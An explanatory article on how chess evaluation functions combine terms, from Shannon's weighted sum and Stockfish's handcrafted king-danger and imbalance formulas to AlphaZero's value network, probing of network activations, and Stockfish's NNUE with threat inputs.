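# Handcrafted weighted-sum evaluation and learned value networks in games: does probing for each term assume the wrong kind of function?

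## What does it mean to evaluate a position by adding up terms, and what is the alternative?

An evaluation function is a rule that scores how good a game position is for one side, without searching ahead. Chess programs have relied on one since the first designs of the late 1940s. For most of that time, people wrote the rule by hand. They listed the features that strong players care about, such as the balance of pieces (material), the number of available moves (mobility) and the safety of the king, gave each a weight, and added up the results. The parts of this sum are called evaluation terms. More recently, the strongest programs have replaced the handwritten rule with a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers are set by training on examples. The network outputs a single score, and nothing in its design requires it to calculate material, mobility or king safety. Yet much of the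 research on these networks looks for exactly those terms, one at a time. Whether this approach makes sense depends on what kind of function the network computes.

In principle, a chess program could do without an evaluation function. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a machine could find out which by following every line of play to its end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how long this would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A machine can play some games perfectly without this search. In Nim, where players take matches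 from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows who wins. Nobody had such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find one.

Chess programs therefore combine a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) defines as assigning a numeric score to a board position. The program tries out moves and replies to a limited depth, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Engines search deeply because their evaluations are approximate. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* page notes that with an exact evaluation, looking one move ahead would be enough.

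### Shannon's weighted sum

Shannon's illustration of an approximate evaluation, in a slightly more compact notation than his own, is this formula:

score = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M + …

Each letter stands for White's count of something minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are for doubled pawns (two on one file, or column), backward pawns (left behind their neighbours) and isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on an adjacent file), and M is for legal moves. The unit is one pawn, though modern engines usually give scores in hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. The king is weighted at 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

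In a simple example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The kings cancel out in the sum.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
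| Legal moves | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.5 |

White is a pawn and a half ahead. White has a rook against Black's bishop, which a chess player would call an advantage of about two pawns, as Shannon put it in his popular article *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950). Black's extra pawn reduces that advantage by one pawn, but the extra pawn is isolated, which adds half a pawn back to White's lead.

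If the bishop is on b7 instead, and it is White's turn, the rook can give checkmate on e8, because the bishop no longer guards that square as it did from c6 and Black's own pawns shut the king in. Yet White's score rises by only a fifth of a pawn, to +1.7, because the bishop has eight moves rather than ten.

Shannon foresaw this kind of problem. He restricted the formula to "relatively quiescent" positions, with no exchange or combination under way, and left the rest to the search, which would find this mate in one move. He said the piece values hold "other things being equal (!)", the 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough estimates, and he thought particular positions could probably contradict any chess principle. In an appendix he listed further candidate terms, including passed pawns, rooks on open files, pins and attacks on squares next to the king, and left their weights to be determined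 by experiment.

The weighted sum outlasted the particular numbers. Nearly seventy years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) still described the evaluation in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, as a linear combination of handcrafted features and weights.

### Value networks, activations and probes

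The same paper introduced the main alternative. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Instead of a handwritten evaluation, it uses a value network, a neural network that takes a position and outputs its expected result. The output v ranges from −1, a certain loss for the side to move, to +1, a certain win. A value of 0.4 could mean five wins, four draws and one loss in ten games.

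Training corrects the network's predictions of game results, and nobody supplies a term for mobility at any stage. The network's parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers in it, start out random. The program plays games against itself, using the network to guide a search, and records the positions in each game with its final result z (−1, 0 or +1). Gradient descent then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error (z − v)², where v is the network's output. If the network outputs 0.2 for a position whose side to move went on to win, the squared error is 0.64, and the correction tends to move the output for that position, and for others that resemble it, a little closer to 1. The network also outputs move probabilities, which training adjusts at the same time. Silver and colleagues repeated this for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, while the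 improving network generated new games.

A network can also be trained to predict the evaluations a search produces instead of game results. In August 2020 the Stockfish project announced a network it had trained on the evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest against the version with the handwritten evaluation.

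A network gets from the board to its final number by computing many intermediate numbers in successive layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Without this step, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are called its activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a network with 20 main layers, each of which has 16,384 activations, none of them labelled.

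A probe is a way of looking for something familiar among those numbers. It is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from the activations, where a concept is any function, defined by people, that assigns a number or a yes/no answer to each position. One of the examples in McGrath and colleagues is the bishop pair: 1 if the side to move still has both bishops, 0 if not. Mobility is a more intricate one. For a concept with a range of values they proceeded roughly as follows:

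- They took 100,000 positions from recorded human games, ran each through the network and stored the activations of one layer.
- They computed the concept's value for each position with ordinary code, in many cases Stockfish's own routines.
- They fitted the weighted sum of activations that came closest to those values, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero.
- They measured the fit on 30,000 further positions as r², the share of the concept's variance that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean.

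They also fitted the same kind of model to the raw board input, to see what the network's computation had added, and to random numbers, to check that the method could not fit just anything. If the weighted sum predicts the concept well, the concept is linearly decodable from that layer. Otherwise, the information may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats presence and linear decodability as different properties.

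Shannon's weighted sum, which combines terms into a value, is easy to confuse with the weighted sum in a linear probe, which combines activations into an estimate of a single term.

### Additive functions and interactions

A function of two inputs is additive if it is the sum of one part that depends only on the first input and another that depends only on the second. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives the same definition for two groups of inputs, U and V, as f(x) = g(x_U) + h(x_V). A weighted sum such as 3a + 2b is the simplest case. The function 3a² + 2b is also additive, but the product a × b is not.

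| a | b | 3a + 2b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the third column, raising b from 0 to 1 adds 2 whatever a is. In the last column, it adds nothing when a is 0 and adds 1 when a is 1. No sum g(a) + h(b) can do this, because raising b in such a sum always adds the same amount, h(1) − h(0). An interaction is the part of a function's output that depends jointly on two or more inputs and that no sum of separate contributions can reproduce. For larger groups, under the definition used in *META-ANOVA* (2024), a function has no interaction among a set of inputs if it is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. So ab + bc + ca contains only two-way interactions, while abc has a three-way one. The mate on e8 is also a three-way interaction, because it requires the rook on the open file, the pawns in front of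 the king and the absence of a guard.

Whether a function is additive depends on the choice of inputs. If c = a × b is itself an input, the product is just c, with no interaction. Changing coordinates can also remove the interaction. With s = a + b and d = a − b, the product equals s²/4 − d²/4, which has one term for s and one for d. Statisticians know this difficulty well, and Berrington de González and Cox (2007) remark in *Interpretation of Interaction* that when the inputs are coordinates of points in a space, other coordinate systems may be easier to interpret.

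Chess evaluation has had this problem from the start. Shannon's formula is additive in the counts he names but not in the positions of individual pieces, because a bishop's legal moves depend on which pieces block it, and a pawn on a7 is isolated only if there is no pawn on the b-file. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that more sophisticated features account for interactions between several pawns and pieces. An engine author can therefore include an interaction within a term and still add the terms together.

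Whether terms interact also depends on the scale of the output. For positive numbers, a × b becomes additive on a log scale, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if a change of scale eliminates it in this way. They point out that if raising b helps when a is small and hurts when a is large, no rescaling of the outcome can remove the interaction. In games, the obvious change of scale is from pawns to expected results. Suppose, for illustration, that an advantage of x pawns gives an expected result of tanh(x/4), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1. An extra pawn then adds 0.24 to the expected result in a level position, but only 0.01 when the player is already eight pawns ahead. Terms that simply add up in pawns therefore interact when the output is an expected result, as it is for AlphaZero's network.

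### Three claims about a term

Someone who reports that a value network "has" king safety could mean any of three things.

1. **The term can be decoded from the activations.** A probe predicts king safety well on new positions.
2. **The network stores the term separately.** Some identifiable part of the activations carries king safety and does not also serve other concepts.
3. **The network adds the term into its value.** King safety makes its own contribution to the output, and the size of that contribution does not depend on the other terms.

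A probe can recover a term from a network's activations whether or not the network adds that term into its value. Suppose a toy network has two terms, a and b, and just two activations, u = a + b and w = a − b. A probe can recover a perfectly as u/2 + w/2, even though each activation mixes a with b. Whether the network adds a into its value depends on how it computes the output from u and w. If the output is 2.5u + 0.5w, it equals the weighted sum 3a + 2b, but if the output is u²/4 − w²/4, it equals the product a × b. The activations are the same in both cases, and so is the probe's score.

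The distinction matters because people who explain a strong program's judgement, or make claims about what it values, often say that the network adds a term into its value when they have shown only that the term can be decoded from the network. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common belief that a linear probe reveals "features that are used by the original model". But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list the step from a successful probe to "the model uses" the property among the inappropriate uses of probing. In their chess research, McGrath and colleagues write that finding a concept in the activations "does not determine how these concepts relate to the outputs", and they studied that relation with a separate regression.

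## How additive were handcrafted evaluations really?

Many of the terms that researchers look for in networks come from Stockfish. Silver and colleagues described Stockfish's handwritten evaluation as a linear combination of features, and the source code mostly matches that description. The program adds up named terms, but some of them contain products and squares, and the last steps adjust the total by an amount that depends on the total itself.

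### The sum

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, kept the full handwritten evaluation, which its developers call "classical", alongside the engine's first network. In the source code that Debian distributes, a debugging function breaks the classical score of a position down into 13 terms: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop), space and "winnable". The first twelve go into a running total through lines such as `score += mobility[WHITE] - mobility[BLACK]`. With Δ for White's figure minus Black's, the sum is:

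score = material + imbalance + Δpawns + Δknights + Δbishops + Δrooks + Δqueens + Δmobility + Δking safety + Δpassed pawns + Δthreats + Δspace

Each term is itself a sum of smaller bonuses and penalties. In the engine's internal units, a knight in the middlegame scores −62 with no available square, −53 with one, −12 with two and +33 with eight. The value of each extra move is no longer constant, as Shannon's 0.1 was, but the program still adds one knight's mobility score to the other's.

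The program doesn't always add up every term. For some simple endings, it calls a specialised function instead of computing the sum. It also stops early if material, imbalance and pawns already give one side a large lead, and it checks the lead again before evaluating threats and space. A threat therefore affects the score only when neither side is already far ahead.

### Middlegame and endgame scores

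Nearly every bonus in the code is a pair of numbers, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. The program keeps two running totals and blends them at the end:

value = φ × middlegame total + (1 − φ) × endgame total

Chess programmers call this tapered evaluation. The weight φ depends on N, the combined value of all pieces other than pawns. In *material.cpp* from a later version of Stockfish, φ = (N − E) / (M − E) when N is between the fixed limits E and M. The weight is 0 when N is below E and 1 when N is above M.

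A rook on an open file gets a bonus of 48 units in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame, so the bonus is 37.5 when φ is one half. If the players exchange queens on the other side of the board, φ can fall and reduce the bonus, even though the rook and its file haven't changed.

For one bonus, even the sign depends on φ. A knight on an outpost (an advanced square that enemy pawns cannot attack) near the edge of the board, with few targets, gets −7 in the middlegame and +36 in the endgame. The bonus is negative while φ is above about 0.84 and positive below that. Berrington de González and Cox point out that no change of output scale can remove this kind of interaction.

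### Material imbalance

The material term gives each piece a value that depends only on its type and square, and the imbalance term corrects that value for the other pieces on the board. In *Stockfish*, a 2010 forum thread, Tord Romstad, one of the engine's original authors, explained the correction by starting from the count that beginners learn, in which a bishop is worth 3 whatever else is present. Two bishops are usually worth more than twice one bishop. The term 0.25 × B × (B − 1), where B is the number of white bishops, adds nothing for one bishop and half a pawn for two. Similarly, the term 0.05 × N × p, where N is the number of white knights and p the number of black pawns, makes each white knight worth 0.05 more for every black pawn.

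Romstad's idea was to include every such product of two piece counts and let automatic tuning find the coefficients. The result is a second-degree polynomial. Some of its middlegame coefficients in the later file, after the division by 16 that the program applies, are:

- about +89 for having both bishops,
- about −13 for each queen on the same side as a bishop pair,
- about +16 for each combination of a knight and a pawn of its own colour.

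A knight thus gets about 125 units from eight friendly pawns, but only 31 from two.

The polynomial helped less than its developers expected. In Stoesser's thread, Joona Kiiski estimated its benefit at perhaps 15 Elo rating points, equivalent to scoring about 52% against a version without it. Marco Costalba recalled that the tuning took more than a month because changing the coefficients had almost no measurable effect. Pairwise corrections to material seem to have helped a little, but the effects were so hard to measure that the tuning may have missed better coefficients.

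### King danger

Interactions are much larger in the king safety term. Stockfish 12 computes a total called king danger for each king. For example, it adds 1,084 units if the enemy can give a safe check with a rook, and 185 for each weakly defended square around the king. It subtracts 873 if the attacker has no queen. When the total exceeds 100, the program subtracts danger² / 4096 from the middlegame score of the king's side and danger / 16 from its endgame score.

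Suppose two attackers each add 1,000 units of danger and nothing else contributes.

| | King danger | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker alone | 1,000 | 244 | 62.5 |
| Second attacker alone | 1,000 | 244 | 62.5 |
| Sum of the two separate penalties | | 488 | 125 |
| Both attackers together | 2,000 | 977 | 125 |

The two attackers' penalties add up exactly in the endgame, but in the middlegame the penalty for both together is twice the sum of their separate penalties. Since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, the extra 488 units come from the 2ab term, which depends on both attackers. For comparison, the basic middlegame bonus for a passed pawn one step from promotion is 277.

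The danger total already contains a product before the program squares it. One of its terms is the number of pieces attacking the area around the king multiplied by the sum of their weights (81 for a knight, 52 for a bishop, 44 for a rook and 10 for a queen). A knight alone contributes 81 and a rook alone 44, but together they contribute 2 × 125 = 250. Squaring the total produces a term that grows with the fourth power of the number of attackers.

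King danger also includes the attacker's lead in mobility, so the program counts mobility twice. If an attacker gains 40 middlegame units of mobility, the mobility term rises by 40, and the king penalty can rise too. The total gain is 40 units against a safe king, about 60 when danger already stands at 1,000, and about 79 when it stands at 2,000. This particular link has little effect on results. In a later version of Stockfish, the developers estimated the benefit of each ingredient of king danger, with mobility at roughly half an Elo point and the attacker's missing queen at roughly 24.

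These details changed from release to release, which matters for probing because McGrath and colleagues took their terms from Stockfish 8, an older version. Early versions looked up the king penalty in a table. The Chess Programming Wiki reproduces one, from a Stockfish formula, that gives 18 centipawns for 10 units of attack, 68 for 20, 260 for 40, and 500 for 61 or more. In that table, a second attacker increases the first one's contribution to the penalty at low levels of danger, but adds nothing once the penalty reaches its maximum.

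*Dev Builds » 20160916-0630* (Next Chess Move, 2016) records a September 2016 code change that replaced a table of this kind with a simpler nonlinear formula. *Raise kingDanger threshold and adjust constant term #2087* (Next Chess Move) describes a later change that partly corrected a side effect of using a quadratic penalty in the middlegame and a linear one in the endgame. Because danger² / 4096 is smaller than danger / 16 whenever danger is below 256, weak attacks had cost more in the endgame than in the middlegame, the reverse of what the developers wanted. They raised the level of danger at which the penalty starts, which removed some of these cases.

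After Stockfish 12, the constants moved only slightly. The knight's weight went from 81 to 76, for instance, while the divisor stayed at 4096.

### The "winnable" adjustment

*Chess*, a set of teaching notes (Cafiero, 2026), gives a readable version of Stockfish's middlegame sum. Every line calculates a term from the position alone except the last, "winnable", which also uses the running total. This term estimates whether the side that is ahead can make progress. In Stockfish 12, the estimate starts at −110 and rises by 12 for each pawn on the board, by 9 for each passed pawn and by 21 if there are pawns on both wings, with further amounts for the positions of the kings. The program adds the result to the endgame score of whichever side is ahead, but the adjustment cannot turn a lead into a deficit.

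In an ending with six pawns, all on one wing and none of them passed, where the kings' positions contribute nothing, the estimate is 72 − 110 = −38. If White has one advantage worth 30 endgame units, the adjustment reduces it to 0. If White has two such advantages, the adjustment reduces their total from 60 to 22, so either one adds to the score only when White also has the other.

The program then multiplies the endgame score by a factor that is lower in drawish endings, such as many with bishops on opposite colours. Finally, it reduces the whole value in proportion to the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. After 40 such moves, with a move by either side counting as one, 60% of the value is left. Both steps scale every term at once, so each term's contribution depends on facts unrelated to that term.

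### Samuel's signature tables

Programmers worried about what a weighted sum leaves out long before Stockfish. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one of the first programs that learned to play a game, checkers. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how the program scored positions with a linear polynomial, a weighted sum of measured properties of the board. In one learning method, the program adjusted the weights itself.

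One of these properties already contained an interaction. Samuel calculated the piece advantage so that the program would trade pieces when ahead and avoid trades when behind. A ratio of piece counts can produce this behavior, but a difference cannot, because an even trade leaves the difference unchanged. Eight pieces against six is a ratio of 1.33, and after four even trades, four against two is a ratio of 2.

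Eight years later, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* counted the assumption of linearity among the program's "most glaring defects" and called it incorrect. He replaced the weighted sum with the signature table. If two properties can each be bad, neutral or good, a weighted sum has one coefficient for each property, while a signature table has nine entries, one for each combination. The program learns a separate value for each entry, so it can learn that one property is valuable only when another is present.

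Samuel used about 27 properties, and even with only three levels each, a single table covering every combination would need more than seven trillion entries. He therefore split the properties into small groups, each with its own table. In one arrangement, nine tables took three properties each, their outputs fed three more tables, and a final table produced the score. Properties could interact freely within a group, but across groups they could interact only through the coarse outputs of their tables.

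Samuel considered the new method much superior to the polynomial. The comparison does not isolate the effect of interactions, because Samuel had also improved how the program learned from recorded expert games. People also still had to supply the list of properties, a defect the tables did not fix.

In the 1990s, Michael Buro, who worked on the board game Othello, studied how to combine features. The Chess Programming Wiki lists two of his papers on the problem, *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995) and *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* (1998).

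### "Linear" or "first-order"?

Samuel could call the linear assumption incorrect because the list of properties was fixed. Without a fixed list, the word "linear" means very little. In a 2009 forum post, *Linear vs. Nonlinear Evalulation*, Isenberg asked other chess programmers whether an evaluation is still linear if it contains the square of a passed pawn's distance from its base rank.

The engine author Harm Geert Muller replied that the claim means nothing until someone adds "as a function of what?" His example was a term that grows with the square of the number of grasshoppers, a piece from chess variants. This term can be written as a weighted sum by using a separate feature for each possible number of grasshoppers. Each feature equals 1 if there are exactly that many grasshoppers and 0 otherwise, and its weight is that number squared (1, 4, 9 and so on).

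Romstad made the same point with ordinary chess. An evaluation that gives a value to each piece on each square is linear in those placements. Adding a penalty for doubled pawns makes it nonlinear in them, because white pawns on c3 and c4 together no longer score the sum of their separate values. Treating each doubled pawn as a feature makes the evaluation linear again. Romstad concluded that every evaluation function can be regarded as linear or nonlinear, depending on the features.

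In Isenberg's thread, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, proposed classifying evaluations by order instead. He defined a first-order evaluation as one that scores features one at a time and adds the scores. A second-order evaluation also combines two features into one score, by multiplying them or by looking them up in a two-dimensional table. Hyatt's example combined the pawn shelter in front of a king with the enemy pieces near that king, since weak pawns make each attacker more valuable. Isenberg accepted the definition, and the Chess Programming Wiki now recommends it.

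Order is a more useful distinction than linearity because "nonlinear" covers both curves in a single feature and interactions between features. Knight mobility in Stockfish 12 is nonlinear in the number of available squares, but it involves only that feature, so it is first-order and can still be added to the other terms. The bonus for a knight and a friendly pawn is a simple product, but the knight's contribution to it depends on the number of pawns. "First-order" therefore means additive, and like additivity it depends on the list of features. Even king danger would be first-order if its squared value were counted as a feature.

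### Additive over terms, but not over pieces

Stockfish 12 is often exactly additive in its own terms. In a middlegame with nearly all the pieces on the board, 14 pawns spread over both wings and kings on g1 and g8, φ is 1, so the endgame total drops out. The winnable estimate is 168 + 21 − 63 − 110 = 16, where the −63 comes from the kings, and the middlegame adjustment has no effect unless the estimate is below −50. If neither side has a large lead, the value is the plain sum of the terms, apart from rounding, a small bonus for the side to move and the reduction for moves without progress. As pieces leave the board, the blending and the endgame adjustments make the terms depend on one another more.

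If the features are the pieces, the same evaluation is far from additive even in that middlegame, as is Shannon's formula. A knight's contribution depends on which squares are free, how many friendly pawns remain, and which other pieces attack the enemy king.

Handcrafted evaluations and value networks therefore both have interactions, and either can be written as a weighted sum if the features are elaborate enough. In the extreme case, the network's own output could serve as the only feature. The two differ in how many interactions they have, how many inputs each interaction involves, and whether the interactions fall within the terms that people have named. Stockfish's developers wrote each combination by hand and could point to the line of code that contains it, while training can produce combinations that nobody has named.

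A probe that predicts Stockfish's king safety from a network's activations has found a quantity that already combines attackers, pawn shelter and mobility. If a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms came close to a network's value, the network would be nearly additive over those terms, but it could still be as far from additive over the pieces as Stockfish is.

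## How does a learned network turn a board into a value?

A value network takes the locations of the pieces as input and computes a value from them in a series of arithmetic steps. Only some of these steps can produce interactions, and following one board position through a network shows which.

In the example position from the first section, White's rook on e1 can give mate on e8 if Black's bishop is on b7, but not if the bishop is on c6, where it guards e8.

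### AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's network takes the board as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. McGrath and colleagues describe twelve planes for the pieces, one for each type and side, with a 1 on every occupied square and a 0 elsewhere. The plane for White's rooks has a single 1, on e1. Two more planes mark repeated positions. The network gets these 14 planes for the current position and each of the previous seven, plus seven planes for the side to move, castling rights and move counters, for a total of 119. No plane records that the rook controls the e-file or that the pawns shut in the king.

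The network processes the planes with 3×3 convolutions. A convolution gives each square a new number, a weighted sum of the numbers on that square and its neighbours, with the same weights all over the board. Each layer does this with 256 sets of weights, so it produces 64 × 256 = 16,384 activations.

A weighted sum cannot create an interaction, but the rectifier, the step that then replaces negative numbers with zero, can. Suppose earlier layers have computed three yes/no facts: r is 1 if the rook controls the e-file, p is 1 if the pawns shut in the king, and g is 1 if a black piece guards e8. One further unit could then compute

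h = max(0, r + p − g − 1)

This equals 1 when r and p are 1 and g is 0, and 0 in the other seven cases, so a single unit can compute the whole three-way interaction behind the mate. The unit is only an illustration, and a trained network may spread the same calculation over many units.

The network cannot combine information about distant pieces immediately, because each convolution carries information only one square further. The rook and the black king are seven ranks apart, so it takes four convolutions before the numbers on a square such as e5 can depend on the rook, the king, the bishop and the pawns together. The network has about 40 convolutions, and every layer after the fourth can combine information about pieces anywhere on the board.

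From the second of the 20 main layers onward, each layer is a residual block. It copies the previous activations, adds a correction that it computes with two more convolutions, and applies the rectifier:

new activations = max(0, old activations + correction(old activations))

Each block computes its correction from everything the earlier blocks have produced, so the corrections that the network adds up are not independent of each other. If the seventh block's correction changes, the eighth's generally changes too.

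After the last block, a component called the value head reduces the 256 numbers on each square to one, computes 256 hidden units from the resulting 64 numbers, and combines those units into the value. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in the 20 main layers, but they did not analyze the further nonlinear steps in the value head.

### The last step is always a weighted sum

If h₁ to h₂₅₆ are the hidden units of the value head, the output is

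v = tanh(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₅₆h₂₅₆)

Before the tanh, AlphaZero's value is exactly a weighted sum of hidden units. The same is true of almost any value network, because designers usually make the last layer linear. This tells us very little about how the value depends on the board, since each hidden unit can depend on the whole board in a complicated way. If one of the units is the mate detector above, with a weight of 0.9, the sum is linear in that unit but still contains a three-way interaction between r, p and g.

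For the value to be a sum of human terms, a much stronger condition has to hold. With c₁, c₂ and so on for terms such as mobility and king safety, there must be functions f₁, f₂ and so on, each of one term only, such that in every position

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + …

up to a constant. The design of the network guarantees the left side and is silent about the right, so researchers have to test the equation on actual positions.

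A successful probe of the last hidden units would not settle the matter, as the toy network in the first section showed. Suppose a weighted sum of these units, q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …, gives king safety exactly. Then for any number α,

Σ wᵢhᵢ = α Σ qᵢhᵢ + Σ (wᵢ − αqᵢ)hᵢ

A network's value can be written as α times king safety plus a remainder. This works for any α, such as 5 or −3, because the remainder changes to compensate. A particular α can be called the weight of king safety only if the remainder does not depend on king safety, and sometimes no such α exists. For example, if a is king safety, b is another feature, each is 0 or 1, and the value is ab, then the remainder is ab − αa. Raising a from 0 to 1 changes the remainder by b − α, and no single α makes that change zero for both values of b.

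### Stockfish's network

Stockfish needs an evaluation that takes much less computation than AlphaZero's. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the 2020 version's speed was about 50 million positions per second, compared with 40,000 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish uses an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design that Yu Nasu introduced for shogi in 2018.

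In the 2020 version, each input feature combines a king's square with the type, owner and square of another piece. Each king has 41,024 features, nearly all of them 0 at any moment. The example position has nine pieces besides the kings, so nine features per king are 1. Each feature has a learned vector of 256 numbers, and the first layer adds up the nine vectors for White's king and, separately, the nine for Black's. When the bishop moves from c6 to b7, the program subtracts one vector from each total and adds another.

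The same property that makes the update fast also makes this layer additive. As long as the kings stay where they are, moving the bishop changes the totals by the same amount whether or not there is a rook on e1. The only interactions so far are between a king and a single piece, because the developers chose features that pair a king with a piece.

The network then clamps the 512 totals to the range from 0 to 127 and passes them through two layers of 32 units each to a single output. Any interaction between the rook, the bishop and the pawns has to arise in these steps, which have about 17,500 parameters, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

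In May 2021 the developers added a second route to the output (Sobczyk 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*). Each feature now also has a single number, and the sum of these numbers goes to the output without passing through the small layers. The previous network gave scores too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material, and the direct route lets the network learn piece values more easily. The developers started these numbers at the old handwritten material values and let training change them.

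The number of pieces on the board, n, selects which weights the network uses. There are eight sets of direct numbers and eight versions of the small layers, and the program picks set k, where k is (n − 1)/4 rounded down. The example position has 11 pieces, counting kings and pawns, so k = 2, as it is for every position with 9 to 12 pieces. The value is

value = Aₖ + Nₖ

where A is the direct sum and N is the output of the small layers.

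| Part of the 2021 network | What it does | Interactions it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Pair a king's square with a piece and its square | King with one piece |
| First layer | Adds up learned vectors | None |
| Direct path (A) | Adds up learned numbers | None |
| Choice of k | Switches weights by piece count | Piece count with everything else |
| Small layers (N) | Combine the clamped totals | Any group of pieces |

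The choice of k has a role similar to φ, the weight that blended middlegame and endgame scores in the handwritten evaluation. But φ changed gradually, while a capture that takes the board from nine pieces to eight replaces all the direct numbers and small layers at once.

A is additive over the pieces if the kings and k stay fixed, but it may not capture the network's full material term, because N depends on the same pieces and training adjusts both parts together. If A gave a knight 300 units and N took 40 away whenever there was a knight, the knight would add 260 units to the network's evaluation, which A alone would not show. The developers did not measure the effect of the direct path by itself. The whole new network gained about 22 Elo points in fast games and 6 in slower ones, but its first layer was also twice as wide.

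By 2025 the first layer had grown to 3,072 numbers, according to Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture*. The small layers had 15 and 32 units, and the network passed on each of the 15 values twice, once clamped and once squared. Squaring a sum that contains a and b produces the term 2ab, as it did in the old king danger formula. Stockfish's developers defined the quantity squared in that formula, while training defines the 15 that the network squares.

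### Removing the handwritten evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept the handwritten evaluation for five releases after they introduced the network. When they deleted it in 2023, they wrote that the idea of taking more inputs for the network or the search from this code "did not materialize". According to the commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old evaluation made up about a quarter of the engine's code. Stockfish had still used it for positions nearly decided by a large material difference, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points in each of three tests of 100,000 games.

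The failure to find useful inputs is weak evidence about what the network computes. Adding mobility as an input would not help if the network already computed it from the piece positions, or if mobility were irrelevant to the network's value. The time needed to calculate mobility could also cancel out a modest benefit. The developers did not list the inputs people had tried.

### Threat inputs

Two years later, the developers did find a relation between pieces that improved the network when added as an input. *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes "threat inputs" as features for pairs of pieces on particular squares, where the first piece attacks the second piece's square. The developers added these to the existing king-and-piece features in November 2025 and first released them in Stockfish 18 in 2026.

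In the example position, the bishop attacks White's pawn on g2 along the long diagonal, so the pair "black bishop on c6, white pawn on g2" is an active threat input. A pawn on d5 would block the diagonal and turn the input off. Whether a threat input is active can therefore depend on every square between the two pieces.

The bishop on c6 prevents the mate by guarding e8, but the inputs still leave this out because e8 is empty and a threat input requires a piece on the attacked square. The small layers would have to derive the guard from the other inputs, or the search would have to find the mate.

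Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17, according to its release announcement. The patch that introduced threat inputs accounts for only a small part of this gain. The first row below gives that patch's test results, converted from wins and losses into Elo. The other rows cover two later changes to the same group of features.

| Change | Fast games | Slower games | Very slow games |
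|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inputs added (November 2025) | +2.0 | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Attacks on kings removed (February 2026) | +2.4 | +1.5 | not reported |
| Pawns blocked by pawns added (April 2026) | +2.5 | +1.4 | not reported |

Each figure is uncertain by roughly one to three points either way. The developers stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which tends to make the estimates for successful patches somewhat too high.

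These gains are the net effect of more accurate values and a slower, and therefore shallower, search. In the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (Pohl, 2025), the engine tester Stefan Pohl put the loss of speed from threat inputs at 20 to 25% compared with a network of the same size without them. On ARM processors the same patch gained about 14 points. The network computes the same function on either kind of processor, so the larger gain there probably reflects a smaller loss of speed. Because the slower search offsets part of the benefit, the Elo gains understate how much the values themselves improved.

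### Attacks on kings, and pawns in pairs

In February 2026 the developers removed the features for pieces attacking a king. The network became 13 megabytes smaller and played no worse, as sscg13 (2026) reports in *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*. Two weeks later, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (Esparza, 2026) described a speed-up that was possible because no threat features involving kings remained.

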